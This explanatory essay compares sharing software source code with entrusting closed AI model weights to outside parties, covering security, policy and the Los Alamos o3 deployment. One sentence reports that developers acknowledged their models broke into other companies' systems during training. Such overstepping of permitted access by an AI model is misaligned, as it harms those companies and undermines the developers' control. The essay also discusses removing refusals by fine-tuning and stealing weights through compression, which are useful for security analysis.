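# How entrusting AI model weights to outside parties differs from sharing source code

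## Source code, model weights and the ways each is handed over

For decades, software companies have let selected outsiders see the source code of their products. Governments check it for hidden functions, business partners take copies to build on, and large customers arrange access in case the supplier goes out of business. AI developers have begun a practice that looks similar. They place the weights of their advanced models, the files that hold what a model has learned, on computers at cloud companies, banks and government laboratories, while keeping them from the public. How far the older practice can guide the newer one depends first on what kind of file is shared.

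### From source code to a running program

Source code is the text of a program as a programmer writes it, in a language such as C or COBOL. A computer cannot execute that text directly. The text "must be changed into object code" first, according to the US Copyright Office's definition in IT Law Wiki's *Source program*. A compiler produces the object code, which is the machine-readable form of the program and is also called the compiled program.

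The law firm Holland & Knight (2022) published a small example, a program that prints the lines "Number 1" to "Number 5". In source form, such a program takes a few lines that set a counter to one, print it, add one and stop after five. The compiler turns those lines into instructions for the processor and discards most of what helped a human reader. The firm then used a decompiler, a tool that reconstructs something like source code from a compiled program. The reconstruction printed the same numbers but was much harder to follow. The counter had become "var_8", the check for whether the count had passed five had become a subtraction followed by a comparison with zero, and several lines only moved values in and out of the processor's storage slots. A patient reader can still work out about twenty lines of this, but a commercial operating system has millions.

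Compiling a program makes its code slower to read, but determined competitors read it anyway. The court opinion in *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), available at Digital Law Online, describes how the games company Accolade took Sega's cartridges, which anyone could buy, and converted their object code back into readable form to learn how to make games for Sega's console.

A vendor can sell the compiled program for customers to install on their own machines, as Microsoft has long done with Word. It can also keep the program on its own servers and let customers use it over a network, without giving them the source code or the compiled program. Visitors to a web page that ran the counting program would see only five lines of text.

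### From training data to a running model

Today's advanced AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple computing units joined by connections of varying strength. The weights are the numbers that set the strength of each connection. Developers produce them by training the network rather than typing them in. They write training code, which is ordinary source code, and assemble a huge collection of text, images and other examples. The code feeds the examples through the network and adjusts the weights slightly whenever the output is wrong. This takes far longer than compiling the counting program, which takes a fraction of a second. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a research survey guided by more than 100 experts, the main round of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system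 from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Developers then train the model further to make it more useful and to teach it to refuse harmful requests. One common method is fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model on a comparatively small set of examples to change its behaviour.

Training produces a file of numbers. To use it, someone has to load it into inference code, a comparatively short program that applies the weights to an input and computes an output. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open source software, therefore counts inference code as part of an AI model, along with the architecture (the layout of the network) and the parameters, which include the weights. The weights file is large by everyday standards but easy to carry. The first *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann, Privitera and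 colleagues, 2025) noted that Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, fits on a USB stick.

Users usually reach a model through other software. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Many systems also include filters that block harmful inputs or outputs, and the operator may monitor what people ask for. A model's safeguards consist of these filters, this monitoring and the refusals it learns in training. The trained refusals are part of the weights and transfer with them. Filters and monitoring work only where somebody runs them, so a developer who hands over only the weights does not pass them on.

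### Which file weights resemble

AI models and conventional programs are produced in fairly similar ways. Training code and training data correspond to source code, since people write or gather them at the start, and weights correspond to the compiled program that a machine runs. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy drew this parallel in a 2017 essay, *Software 2.0*, arguing that training a network "compiles the dataset into the binary" (the compiled program). He also conceded that the resulting networks work well but that it is very hard to tell how, much like a compiled program without its source code.

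Bengio and colleagues placed weights similarly in a table that matched levels of access to AI models with familiar kinds of software. They compared a chatbot that users reach only through an application to Google Docs, and weights that anyone may download to proprietary desktop software such as Microsoft Word. They compared models released with training data and code as well to software whose source code is available: the game engine Unreal Engine where the licence restricts use, and Firefox and Linux where it does not. On this reading, someone who downloads only the weights is like someone who has installed Word, because they have a working copy but cannot see how Microsoft built it. The 2026 edition keeps the same levels of access, with newer models as examples, but drops the software comparisons. The Word comparison is therefore a helpful illustration from one edition, and the case for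 it rests on the steps by which weights and software are produced.

Model weights partly fill the role of source code, because developers who want to change a model usually train its existing weights further and seldom return to the raw data. A programmer who wants to change a program edits its source code and compiles it again. The Open Source Initiative says in its questions and answers on *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* that equating training data with source code is a common misunderstanding, because nobody programs an AI system in the conventional way. Its definition still requires "open source weights" to come with the code that produced them and information about the training data.

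Model weights run like a compiled program but are even harder to read. The vendor of a compiled program almost always keeps a readable original, but no such original exists for weights, even for the developer. Bengio and colleagues noted that engineers can explain what individual files and lines of a web search engine do, whereas AI developers have only a minimal ability to explain why a model made one decision and not another.

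### How vendors share source code

The most restrictive way to share code is supervised reading, in which the recipient may look at the code but not take a copy. One example is Microsoft's Government Security Program, which began in January 2003. At first, according to Directions on Microsoft's *Government Access to Source Code Expanded* (2003), officials had to travel to the company's campus to see the most sensitive sections of Windows. Microsoft now gives agencies read-only access to selected code through a web portal, and they can inspect code more deeply at its five secure "Transparency Centers" in the United States, Singapore, Brazil, China and Ireland. Participation is free, but only national or federal agencies that can sign an agreement may join.

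These readers wanted assurance that the product contained no backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off. Microsoft said that access could help reassure customers that its products hold no hidden "back doors", in a statement that appears in eWeek's *NATO Signs Onto Microsoft's Government Security Program*. This is the vendor's account of its customers' worries, but the early membership makes it believable. Route Fifty's *Microsoft to let national governments review source code* (2003) named NATO and Russia's agency for government communications among the first to sign, and the Russian agency had obvious reasons to wonder what an American operating system might contain.

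A licensed copy goes further by letting the recipient take the code away and work on it within the contract's limits, usually to adapt the product to its own needs. Game studios do this with Unreal Engine. Route Fifty reported that several of Microsoft's other code-sharing licences in the early 2000s also served product support and development. The limits can be tight. For example, an older Microsoft licence let governments review the Windows code but not compile it with their own changes.

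The third method is escrow, in which the vendor deposits a copy of the source code with a neutral agent. The agent releases it to the customer only on agreed conditions, typically the vendor's bankruptcy or its failure to maintain the product. Escrow assures the customer that the software can still be maintained if the vendor stops supporting it, but the customer may never see the code.

In all of these arrangements, the recipient has usually bought the compiled program already. A ministry that reads the Windows source code, for example, already runs Windows. The source code lets the recipient check, alter or maintain a product it can already use.

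### How developers place closed weights with others

A closed model is one whose weights the developer does not publish. Its customers normally receive less than buyers of Windows did. They send requests to a service, which runs the model on machines they do not control and returns only the answers. Developers who move closed weights off their own machines do so in one of four main ways, which differ in who owns the building and who runs the machines.

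The most established way to hand over model weights is through a cloud partner. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, rents out models from several developers through a service named Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data protection* page, the developer delivers its model and AWS copies the software into accounts that AWS owns and operates, one for each developer in each region. The developer has no access to those accounts, so it cannot see customers' prompts or the logs. The partner therefore takes on some of the work of watching for misuse. For certain models, AWS keeps inputs and outputs for up to 30 days so that automated checks can look for abuse, and does not share them with the developer, according to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

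The weights can also go to the customer's own site, which is called on-premises deployment. When a vendor runs the deployment, the customer supplies space and power while the vendor installs and operates the machines. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models became available in this form through AWS in December 2026, and Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) adds that OpenAI's models are becoming available too. AWS operates the machines but the model developer owns the weights, so the developer is trusting AWS to protect them inside a customer's building.

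A customer may instead run the machines itself, as is already routine with models whose weights are public. The law firm Cooley explains in *Unlocking the Weights* that sensitive data then never has to leave the company, but the company must secure the system, control who may use it, monitor that use and guard against inappropriate content. A customer that ran closed weights with its own staff would have the same duties and would also have to protect another firm's trade secret.

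The most isolated form is a government machine on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to outside networks. The developer cannot monitor the machine remotely, and updates reach it only when someone brings them in. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) has a closely similar arrangement, running OpenAI's o3 model on a supercomputer on a classified network.

Most of these recipients want to keep their data where it is. Public bodies, firms in heavily regulated industries and organisations in countries with strict data laws are often not allowed to send certain records to an outside server. The Turkish bank Akbank, one of the early adopters that Wheatley (2026) describes in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments*, has to follow local rules on where it keeps data. Some recipients also want independence from the vendor, so that a price rise, a commercial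 dispute or a foreign government's order cannot cut off a service they rely on. If the vendor operates a machine in the customer's building, the data stays on site but the customer still depends on the vendor. Only a customer that runs the model itself could keep using it if the vendor withdrew, and even then it would get no new versions.

This wish for independence resembles the motive behind escrow, and customers who want to fine-tune a model resemble those who want source code so they can adapt a product. Customers rarely ask for weights in order to inspect them, whereas governments asked to read the Windows source code because they were suspicious of what it might contain. Banks, for example, ask for models on site because they want to use them there.

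### Entrusting and publishing

In all four arrangements the developer entrusts the weights, meaning that it gives a copy only to a party it has chosen, on agreed terms. The model is still closed, even when a customer stores the weights on its own premises. Publishing weights means letting anyone download them, which makes the model open-weight. An open-weight model need not be open source, since many come with restrictive licences and without their training code or data.

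Most research and policy writing on access to weights is about publishing them. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, described the effects of making weights widely available. People can customise the model beyond what its developer intended, including by removing safeguards. The developer can no longer see how people use the model and cannot withdraw it. Users can also run the model on their own computers without sharing data with the developer.

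Entrusting weights to a customer preserves private use on local machines, which is what the customer is paying for. Customisation depends on whether the recipient can access the file or only send requests to it. The developer loses only some control. Unlike with an anonymous downloader, it knows who has the copy, has a contract with them, and can demand the copy back as long as the recipient is honest and the file has not leaked.

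Writers on the publication of weights recognise intermediate cases. NTIA mentions giving weights to vetted researchers but not to the general public. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of open-weight release, with more openness for models that their developers have shown to be safe. But closed weights on a customer's premises do not fit neatly into the usual schemes. The table of access levels in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* goes directly from models used through a developer's interface to models that anyone can download. The same chapter discusses the theft and leakage of closed weights but has no category for weights that a developer hands over deliberately.

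Only some findings about open-weight models therefore apply directly to weights entrusted to a bank or a laboratory. Experiments on what a person can do with the weights, such as removing trained refusals, apply to any recipient who can access the file. Estimates of the harm from release are harder to apply. They usually concern marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do without it, and they assume that everyone, including the most malicious user, has a copy. Entrusted weights become that widely available only if the recipient's copy leaks, so an estimate of the danger also has to include the chance of a leak.

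## Three views on whether experience with source code applies to weights

Writers disagree about how much experience with source code applies to weights. Some hold that weights are a different kind of thing, so decades of sharing code are a poor guide. Others hold that weights are software and differ from source code only in degree. A third, more technical group thinks the type of file matters less than whether the recipient can copy it, and hardware might prevent copying. Most of these arguments come from the debate over publishing models and need some adapting to apply to entrusted copies.

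### Weights as a different kind of thing

This argument goes back to 2019, when OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It released the model in stages and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". The phrase comes from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw in a program usually tells the vendor first and publishes once the vendor has had time to fix it. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and published their version. One of them also compared the release to security practice, objecting that security researchers often wait only about a month before they publish a flaw, while OpenAI was waiting several months.

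Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, thought the AI field was borrowing too freely from computer security's debates about disclosure. They asked when publishing something helps defenders more than attackers. The answer depends on whether each group would have got the knowledge anyway and whether it can put the knowledge to use. For defenders, it also depends on how many people will work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to spread.

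Publishing software flaws does well on these tests. Programmers can often write a patch (a correction to the code) within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers might well have found the flaw themselves, so they learn little from its publication. Shevlane and Dafoe contrasted this with a researcher's 2003 discovery of how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only fully effective remedy was to replace the locks in each building.

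Shevlane and Dafoe thought much of AI misuse was more like exploiting flaws in locks than flaws in software. In one of their examples, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The fraud relied on people recognising each other by voice, a useful habit that no vendor can patch. Software that detects artificial voices might help, but attackers can train their systems to evade it, and using it widely could mean monitoring ordinary phone calls. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would help attackers more than defenders in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They considered only deliberate misuse, not the wider benefits of publication.

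*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) applies this reasoning to AI models. It argues that a developer who knows about a flaw in a model may still be unable to fix it properly. Researchers understand little of how advanced models work internally, so they may not find the cause. Some faults, such as bias, come from training data that nobody can clean completely. Outputs also vary from one run to the next, which makes it hard to rule out every bad one.

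Even if a safety update works, the people whose use it is meant to restrict may not install it. A laptop owner benefits from a security patch because the flaw puts the owner at risk. But a safety update to a model often removes an ability, so a user who wants that ability has a reason to keep the old version. Seger and colleagues had anonymous downloaders in mind, but a customer that runs entrusted weights with its own staff also decides whether to install an update.

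The other half of the argument is about how much a copy is worth to whoever obtains it. Seger and colleagues estimated that the largest Llama 2 model, which Meta released in 2023, cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train. Running it on a 750-word prompt cost between 0.2 and 6 cents. Anyone who obtains the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, used the same gap to explain why weights deserve more protection than other parts of an AI system. The weights combine the results of the computing power, data and improvements in method that went into training. To misuse them, a thief needs only the model's architecture, which they might be able to infer from the weights, and computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens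 (about 750 words). RAND also thought weights were easier to guard than the knowledge around them. The files of leading models run to terabytes, so security staff have some chance of noticing if someone copies them out, whereas an engineer can memorise the architecture.

A newer RAND report complicates this ranking. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) examined the techniques and know-how behind AI systems, which developers keep in source code, documents, conversations and memory. They wrote that stolen weights give an adversary "immediate, deployable capability". A stolen training method gives no working model, but a capable rival can use it to build successive generations of models. Such methods are valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months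 because of better algorithms. The report concluded that certain insights are, in some respects, worth more than any single model.

A developer's source code can be a greater loss than its weights, depending on who takes it. A criminal with little money gains far more from weights, but a large company or a state with its own chips, data and engineers may gain more from the training code. Code and weights are also hard to separate completely because, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, weights can reveal some of the methods that produced them.

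Applied to entrusted weights, the argument is roughly that sharing source code was tolerable because the vendor could fix the flaws a leak exposed for everyone, whereas a leaked model works for whoever holds it and the developer cannot patch it. This does not rule out all entrusting, and Seger and colleagues themselves suggested letting selected outside auditors download models as a less risky alternative to publishing them.

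### Weights as software

People who see weights as software accept most of these facts. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, agree that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them. They deny that this settles how dangerous a release is. A model may give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, for instance, but so do public websites. What counts is marginal risk, and they set out six steps for estimating it, based on the way computer security specialists analyse threats. One of their worked examples is the use of AI to search for flaws in software:

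1. Name the threat, including who might carry it out and with what resources. Here it is hackers, small groups or states that use a model to find flaws they can exploit.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open-weight models. Attackers already had automated tools for finding flaws.
3. Describe the existing defences. Defenders can run the same tools first, protect systems in several layers and pay outsiders who report flaws.
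4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated the search with one.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to any added risk. They can use the models too, and they have better access to their own systems.
6. State the assumptions. This analysis assumes that defenders will keep having the better tools and will invest in using them.

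Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk in this case to be low. Using the same steps, they reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images of real people made without their consent. Open-weight image models had made such images much easier for non-experts to produce, the models could run on a laptop, and there were already victims. Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six incomplete, including Seger and colleagues' discussion of cyberattacks. They added that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily wrong. They also acknowledged that their method does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of.

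The conclusion about software flaws needs to be reassessed for the models of 2026. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that by August both OpenAI and Anthropic had acknowledged that their models broke into other companies' systems during training. Those models are closed, and the incidents do not show that attackers now have the advantage. But they make the sixth step, which assumes one side has the better tools, much harder to accept than it was in 2024.

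The fourth step is useful for entrusted weights because an analyst can compare a release either with the world as it is or with a more restricted release of the same model. For a bank that wants to run a model on its own premises, the natural comparison is the same bank using that model through the developer's service, where safeguards also sometimes fail.

NTIA took a similar approach in 2024. It counted a risk as marginal only if publishing the weights made the risk greater than keeping them closed would, the risk exceeded what other technology, such as a search engine, already posed, and future releases would add to what published models already allowed. NTIA did not think that the existence of one unsafe model made it wise to publish another. It also admitted that relying on this kind of evidence has a weakness, because the evidence may arrive only after the model is published.

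The agency concluded that government "should not restrict the wide availability of model weights" (quoted in Dahlgren 2024, *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*). It also said it could not yet tell whether the marginal risks of open models outweighed their benefits. Dahlgren, writing for the think tank CSIS, went further in treating weights as ordinary software. The US armed forces already run Linux on warships and satellites, and Dahlgren thought open-weight models could become a similar base for contractors to build on. A buyer that lacks the weights depends on the original vendor for every repair and adjustment. The US Army had recently rejected an aircraft bid that was $3.6 billion cheaper because the bidder offered incomplete access to the technical data needed for maintenance. Customers ask for source code in escrow for much the same reason. Dahlgren doubted that developers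 of closed models would let other vendors modify their weights, and saw this as a reason for the Pentagon to want open models.

Some developers of closed models let customers hold a copy of the weights. Mistral and Cohere license models for customers to run on their own infrastructure, much as vendors have long licensed databases. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights while a model is running, lists Mistral with OpenAI and Anthropic among the providers that give up physical control of the hardware that runs their models.

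In the United States, the policy of leaving open weights alone has outlasted the administration that NTIA served. In August 2026 the White House showed AI companies a framework for testing advanced models before release. The framework leaves out open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). According to Xinhua, it asks developers to voluntarily submit closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities, but an open-weight model could still face review after a leap in ability. Software companies want that policy to continue, and their trade group, the Business Software Alliance, told NTIA in 2024 that specific policies should wait for a better understanding of marginal risk. In December 2026 it urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to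 preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off for all customers, according to Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. The testing framework was still unpublished in October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI …*, noted that outsiders could not tell whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A developer that entrusts a leading closed model to a foreign ministry may therefore face more official scrutiny than one that publishes a weaker model. That makes sense if officials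 care more about how capable a model is than about the type of access.

### Whether the recipient can copy the file

Both positions so far assume that a customer who can run a model on its own machines can also copy it. Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming “Open AI”*, reject that assumption. In their view, owners have to choose between publishing weights and renting out access to a hosted model only because of the limits of present technology. They want models that people can run themselves while the owner keeps control and gets paid.

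The main candidate for making this work is confidential computing, a set of chip features meant to protect data from the machine's operator even while the chip is processing it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) makes the most confident case, saying that the operator can run a model "without being able to read or alter it" and that the open question is how much this slows the model down. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends the same protection for weights and for training code. If it works, the difference between weights and code matters much less, because the operator can copy neither.

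Ways to lock a model vary in strength. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes an encrypted file format that makes a copied weights file useless without the key. The software still has to decrypt the weights on the user's machine, so the format alone gives limited protection against a user who controls that machine. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) likens hardware protection to digital rights management, the technology that film and music companies use to prevent copying. Its most extreme example is Taalas, a company that builds the weights of a single model into the circuits of a chip. The chip produces about 17,000 tokens per second for each user, roughly ten times the speed of a graphics processor (GPU), the usual chip for AI. The customer gets no separate weights file, and the machine can run only that model.

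The idea suits weights better than source code. A ministry that wants to check Windows for backdoors has to read the code, and its experts can remember or photograph what they read. A bank that wants a model to process its documents needs only the model's outputs. RAND likewise observed that most uses of weights do not require full read access, so developers can put them behind interfaces that resist copying. On this view, the history of code sharing makes sharing weights look more dangerous than it has to be.

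A customer that runs the model in its own building has physical access to the hardware. *CloakLM* warns that someone with this access can still recover unencrypted weights from a GPU's memory, even with confidential computing switched on. A developer that relied on confidential computing to protect its weights would also have to trust the chip makers. Cohere's *Security Model* describes a product that uses this kind of hardware to keep customers' data from whoever operates the machine. Among the things those customers must trust are the processor's hardware and firmware, NVIDIA's GPUs, and an Intel service that checks what the machine is running.

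### Which part of the harm each view disputes

A simple expression shows where the three positions conflict. For one recipient, the expected harm to the public from entrusting a model is

expected harm = M + p × L

Here M is the expected harm from the recipient's own misuse, p is the chance that its copy leaks, and L is the harm a leak would cause. These terms exclude the developer's lost sales and the benefits to the customer.

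Those who think weights differ in kind from source code base their case mainly on L. Leaked source code does harm until the vendor fixes the flaws it exposed, but a leaked model keeps working for whoever has it, so L is large and a patch does not reduce it. They would also expect M to be higher than for code, since a recipient with full access can fine-tune the model to remove its refusals.

People who regard weights as software reply that L should include only marginal harm. If an equally capable open-weight model is already available, a leak gives criminals almost nothing new, so L is close to zero. Even for a leading model, L falls as open-weight models catch up. They have less to say about p, because they could argue about published weights without estimating it.

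Supporters of hardware protection concentrate on reducing p. They can accept the highest estimate of L and still favour entrusting weights to outside parties, provided the hardware makes a leak very unlikely. M is harder for them to reduce, because a customer that cannot copy a model can still ask it for help with something harmful unless the protected system also contains filters that the customer cannot switch off.

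Invented figures show how much these disagreements matter. If a leak would do $1 billion of harm and one customer has a 1% chance of leaking, the expected harm is $10 million. If open-weight models already made 95% of that harm possible, the expected harm would fall to $500,000. If instead hardware cut the chance of a leak to one in 10,000, it would fall to $100,000, though a leak would still do $1 billion of harm. With twenty customers, each with an independent 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak rises to about 18%, and one leak may be enough to make the model available to everyone.

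Much of this depends on facts that people can investigate. L depends on how much more someone can do with a copy of the weights than with a copy of source code, and on whether a developer can do anything once a copy is out. Past leaks by trusted recipients give some idea of p, as do attempts to break the hardware by people with physical access to it. M depends on how cheaply a recipient can retrain a model for harmful purposes. Governments also wanted source code for assurance that the product contained no backdoor, and the expression leaves this benefit out. If inspecting weights cannot provide that assurance, entrusting them lacks one of the main benefits that justified sharing code.

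## Reading code compared with running a model

How much harm a leak would do (L in the expression above) depends first on what a stranger can do with the file. RAND describes weights as the parameters that "encode the core capabilities" of a model. People who think weights differ in kind from source code usually mean something similar, that someone with the weights has the product itself rather than only the instructions for building it, as they would with source code.

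That contrast slightly overstates how different weights are, since a compiled program runs too. The difference is in what the recipient already had. Ministries that read the Windows source code were already running Windows, whereas a bank that receives the weights of a closed model gets a working model it did not have. How much that matters depends on what else the bank, or a thief, would need to use the model.

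### What each needs before it works

Suppose one person has the complete source code of a large online service, such as a search engine or a marketplace, and another has the weights of a large language model.

| What the holder needs | Source code of an online service | Weights of a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Compilers and build scripts, often in particular versions or made in-house | An inference program, often free to download |
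| Missing parts | Licensed libraries, code stored elsewhere, settings and passwords | A description of the architecture and the table that turns text into numbers |
| Data | An index of the web, product listings, customer records | None, for most uses |
| Machines | Often thousands of servers | Enough accelerator chips (GPUs or similar) to hold the weights |
| Staff | Engineers who know the code | A few people who can run a GPU server |
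| Users | Often essential, since a marketplace needs buyers and sellers | None |

Setting up the tools and replacing missing parts mostly takes patience. An engineer has to find the right versions of many libraries and write substitutes for whatever the company kept elsewhere. Coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs with little supervision, have made this easier because they can read error messages and try fixes for hours. But they cannot supply the data or the users, and a search engine without its index returns no results even if its code compiles.

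Software that runs on a single machine needs much less besides its source code than an online service does. Someone with the complete source code of a word processor or a game, and the right compiler, can build a working copy. Studios that license Unreal Engine routinely build it from source. The claim that source code is useless by itself is therefore true of online services but false for much desktop software.

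The most important difference between sharing weights and sharing source code concerns data. A search engine's code looks things up in a separate index, but a model's weights contain much of what the model learned from its training data. Whoever holds the weights can therefore get answers without the training data or the training code.

The inference program is seldom an obstacle either. Many companies serve open-weight models with vLLM, a free program that reads a weights file and a short description of the model's architecture. A closed model may have an unusual architecture that no public program supports. A customer would get the right software from the developer, but a thief might have to write the missing part, where a small error can turn the model's answers into nonsense. Writing it takes skilled people some time, but they do not have to retrain the model.

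### A model with one trillion parameters

Developers of leading closed models generally do not publish the models' sizes, so the figures here are illustrative. Suppose a model has one trillion parameters and the developer stores each in one byte (8 bits).

- **Size:** one trillion parameters at one byte each take up 1 terabyte (TB), or 1,000 gigabytes (GB).
- **Copying:** 1 TB is 8 trillion bits. A connection that carries 10 gigabits per second transfers it in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.
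- **Running:** a server with eight chips of 192 GB each has 1,536 GB of chip memory. The weights fit, with about 500 GB left for the text the model is working on.

This example assumes a fast connection of the kind found in data centres. At 100 megabits per second, closer to a good home connection, the same copy takes about 22 hours. Source code is far smaller, so it is easier to take, although weights are easier to use once taken. Fifty million lines of code at 40 characters each come to 2 GB, which the faster connection carries in under two seconds.

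RAND's hope that security staff would notice such a large file leaving looks less realistic than it did in 2024. In tests on small models, Brown, Rivera and colleagues found that a thief could compress weights far more than ordinary users do (*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, 2026). Defences that rely on file size therefore protect less than their designers assumed. File size offers even less protection against a recipient's own staff, who may be able to copy the weights to a portable drive.

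Running the model costs very little compared with training it. Suppose the model cost $300 million to develop, in line with the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and each chip rents for $5 an hour. The eight-chip server then costs $40 an hour, or about $350,000 a year, so $300 million would rent it for roughly 850 years. Rental prices vary, but even at three times the assumed price, the money would last about 285 years.

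A week on that server costs less than $7,000. A criminal group or a small firm can pay that, though neither could have trained the model. One server can handle a team's use but not the public's. A company that wanted to offer the model to millions of people, as its developer does, would need many more servers, at a much higher cost.

### OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos

Under an agreement from January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory has run an OpenAI model with closed weights on a network that OpenAI cannot reach from outside. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) announced that the company would work with Microsoft to install "o1 or another o-series model" on Venado, one of the lab's supercomputers. OpenAI trained the o-series, its reasoning models, to work through a problem in steps before answering.

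In May 2025 an OpenAI representative, accompanied by armed security, brought the weights of o3 to the lab in locked metal briefcases, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, which draws on a reporter's visit in January 2026. The lab also named o3 in its statement of 28 August 2025, but the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the US nuclear weapons laboratories, released nearly the same text with "o-series" in place of "o3" (NNSA, 2025).

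Venado is far larger than the server in the worked example. Los Alamos National Laboratory lists 2,560 Grace Hopper superchips, each combining an ordinary processor with an NVIDIA GPU, and 920 superchips with only ordinary processors, which together make up the 3,480 that Vox counted. o3's size is not public. If it were as large as the trillion-parameter model, and each of Venado's GPUs had only half the memory of the chips in the example, sixteen GPUs could hold it, which is less than 1% of the machine. The lab could use the rest to run more copies for more people, or for its physics simulations.

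Sources differ on when Venado moved to a classified network. In January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory wrote that the machine "will be moved". On 1 May, the laboratory's *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (2025) described the machine's new work "as it moves to a classified network". The laboratory's newsletter item of 11 June, *Laboratory partners with OpenAI to advance national security* (2025), again put the move in the future, but it mostly repeats the January announcement. The statement of 28 August placed the move "earlier this year", while Vox dates it to August.

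The move was most likely under way by May and complete by 28 August. The lab announced in August that o3 was running on the classified network, but the machine may have moved before that month, since "earlier this year" would be an odd way to describe something that had just happened.

Scientists at Los Alamos share the model with colleagues at the two other main nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. They use it from their desktop computers, much as other people use ChatGPT. According to the lab's August statement, Venado's tasks include studying how plutonium ages and working on protection against biological threats. Officials also told Vox that AI could help them analyse weapons data and look for safer explosives.

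In its January announcement, OpenAI promised "careful and selective review of use cases", with advice on safety from OpenAI researchers who hold security clearances. This gives the company some say in what the labs use the model for, but reviewing proposed uses provides much less oversight than seeing each request.

The case is good evidence that weights can work without the developer's servers. The weights arrived in a few briefcases, and within about three months scientists at three laboratories had a working service. It is weaker evidence about what a thief could do, because OpenAI and Microsoft took part in the installation, and the announcements do not describe the software they supplied with the weights. Los Alamos also has supercomputing specialists whose expertise few other recipients can match.

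### Code that is a capability in itself

Some source code is as ready to use as a weights file. A program in a language such as Python needs no separate compiling step, because a free program called an interpreter runs the text directly, much as an inference program applies weights. A short attack tool may work within minutes of a download. In 2016 Mirai's creator published the source code for the program, which took over home cameras and routers by trying common factory-set passwords, and other criminals soon ran their own versions.

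This is a sound objection to any rule that treats all code as harmless text. A company that shares the source code of its attack tools gives its partner something that can do damage the same day, and it should take as much care as a company that shares weights. But the objection hardly applies to the kinds of programs that most experience with code sharing comes from. Windows, whose code governments read, and Unreal Engine, whose code studios adapted, are not weapons.

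Attack tools are also narrower than advanced AI models. Mirai could break into devices that still had their factory passwords, and its new owners had to rewrite it to do anything else. Someone with an advanced model's weights can ask the model for help with many different tasks, including writing new attack tools. As of 2026, attack tools are therefore a partial exception to the distinction between code and weights, but the distinction largely holds for ordinary commercial software.

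### The software around a hosted model

The developer of a hosted service adds web search, a place to run code, access to files, and agent software. The agent software passes the model's instructions to other programs and returns the results, so that the model can work through a long task. A weights file includes none of these additions, so someone who copied it and typed in a question would get back only text.

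This mattered more when few people outside the leading companies knew how to build such software. Free agent programs and search tools are now easy to find. Even the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has leaked, though it can't do anything without a model.

Open-weight models show that a company can match a leading product, or come within months of it, without having that product's private software. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which benchmarks reportedly put level with Anthropic's Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Dellinger, 2026, *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun*). Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, thought it was only about as good at agentic coding as the best public models of early 2026. Such comparisons measure a model together with the software around it, so they cannot show how much each contributes.

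Los Alamos National Laboratory provides similar evidence. Its copy of o3 is not connected to the internet and so cannot search the web, but Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at the lab, told Vox that demand was overwhelming from the start. "I was surprised how fast people became dependent on it," he said. Grider runs the machine and gave no usage figures, so this is only his impression. But the lab also reported increased use of the models after a year of the partnership.

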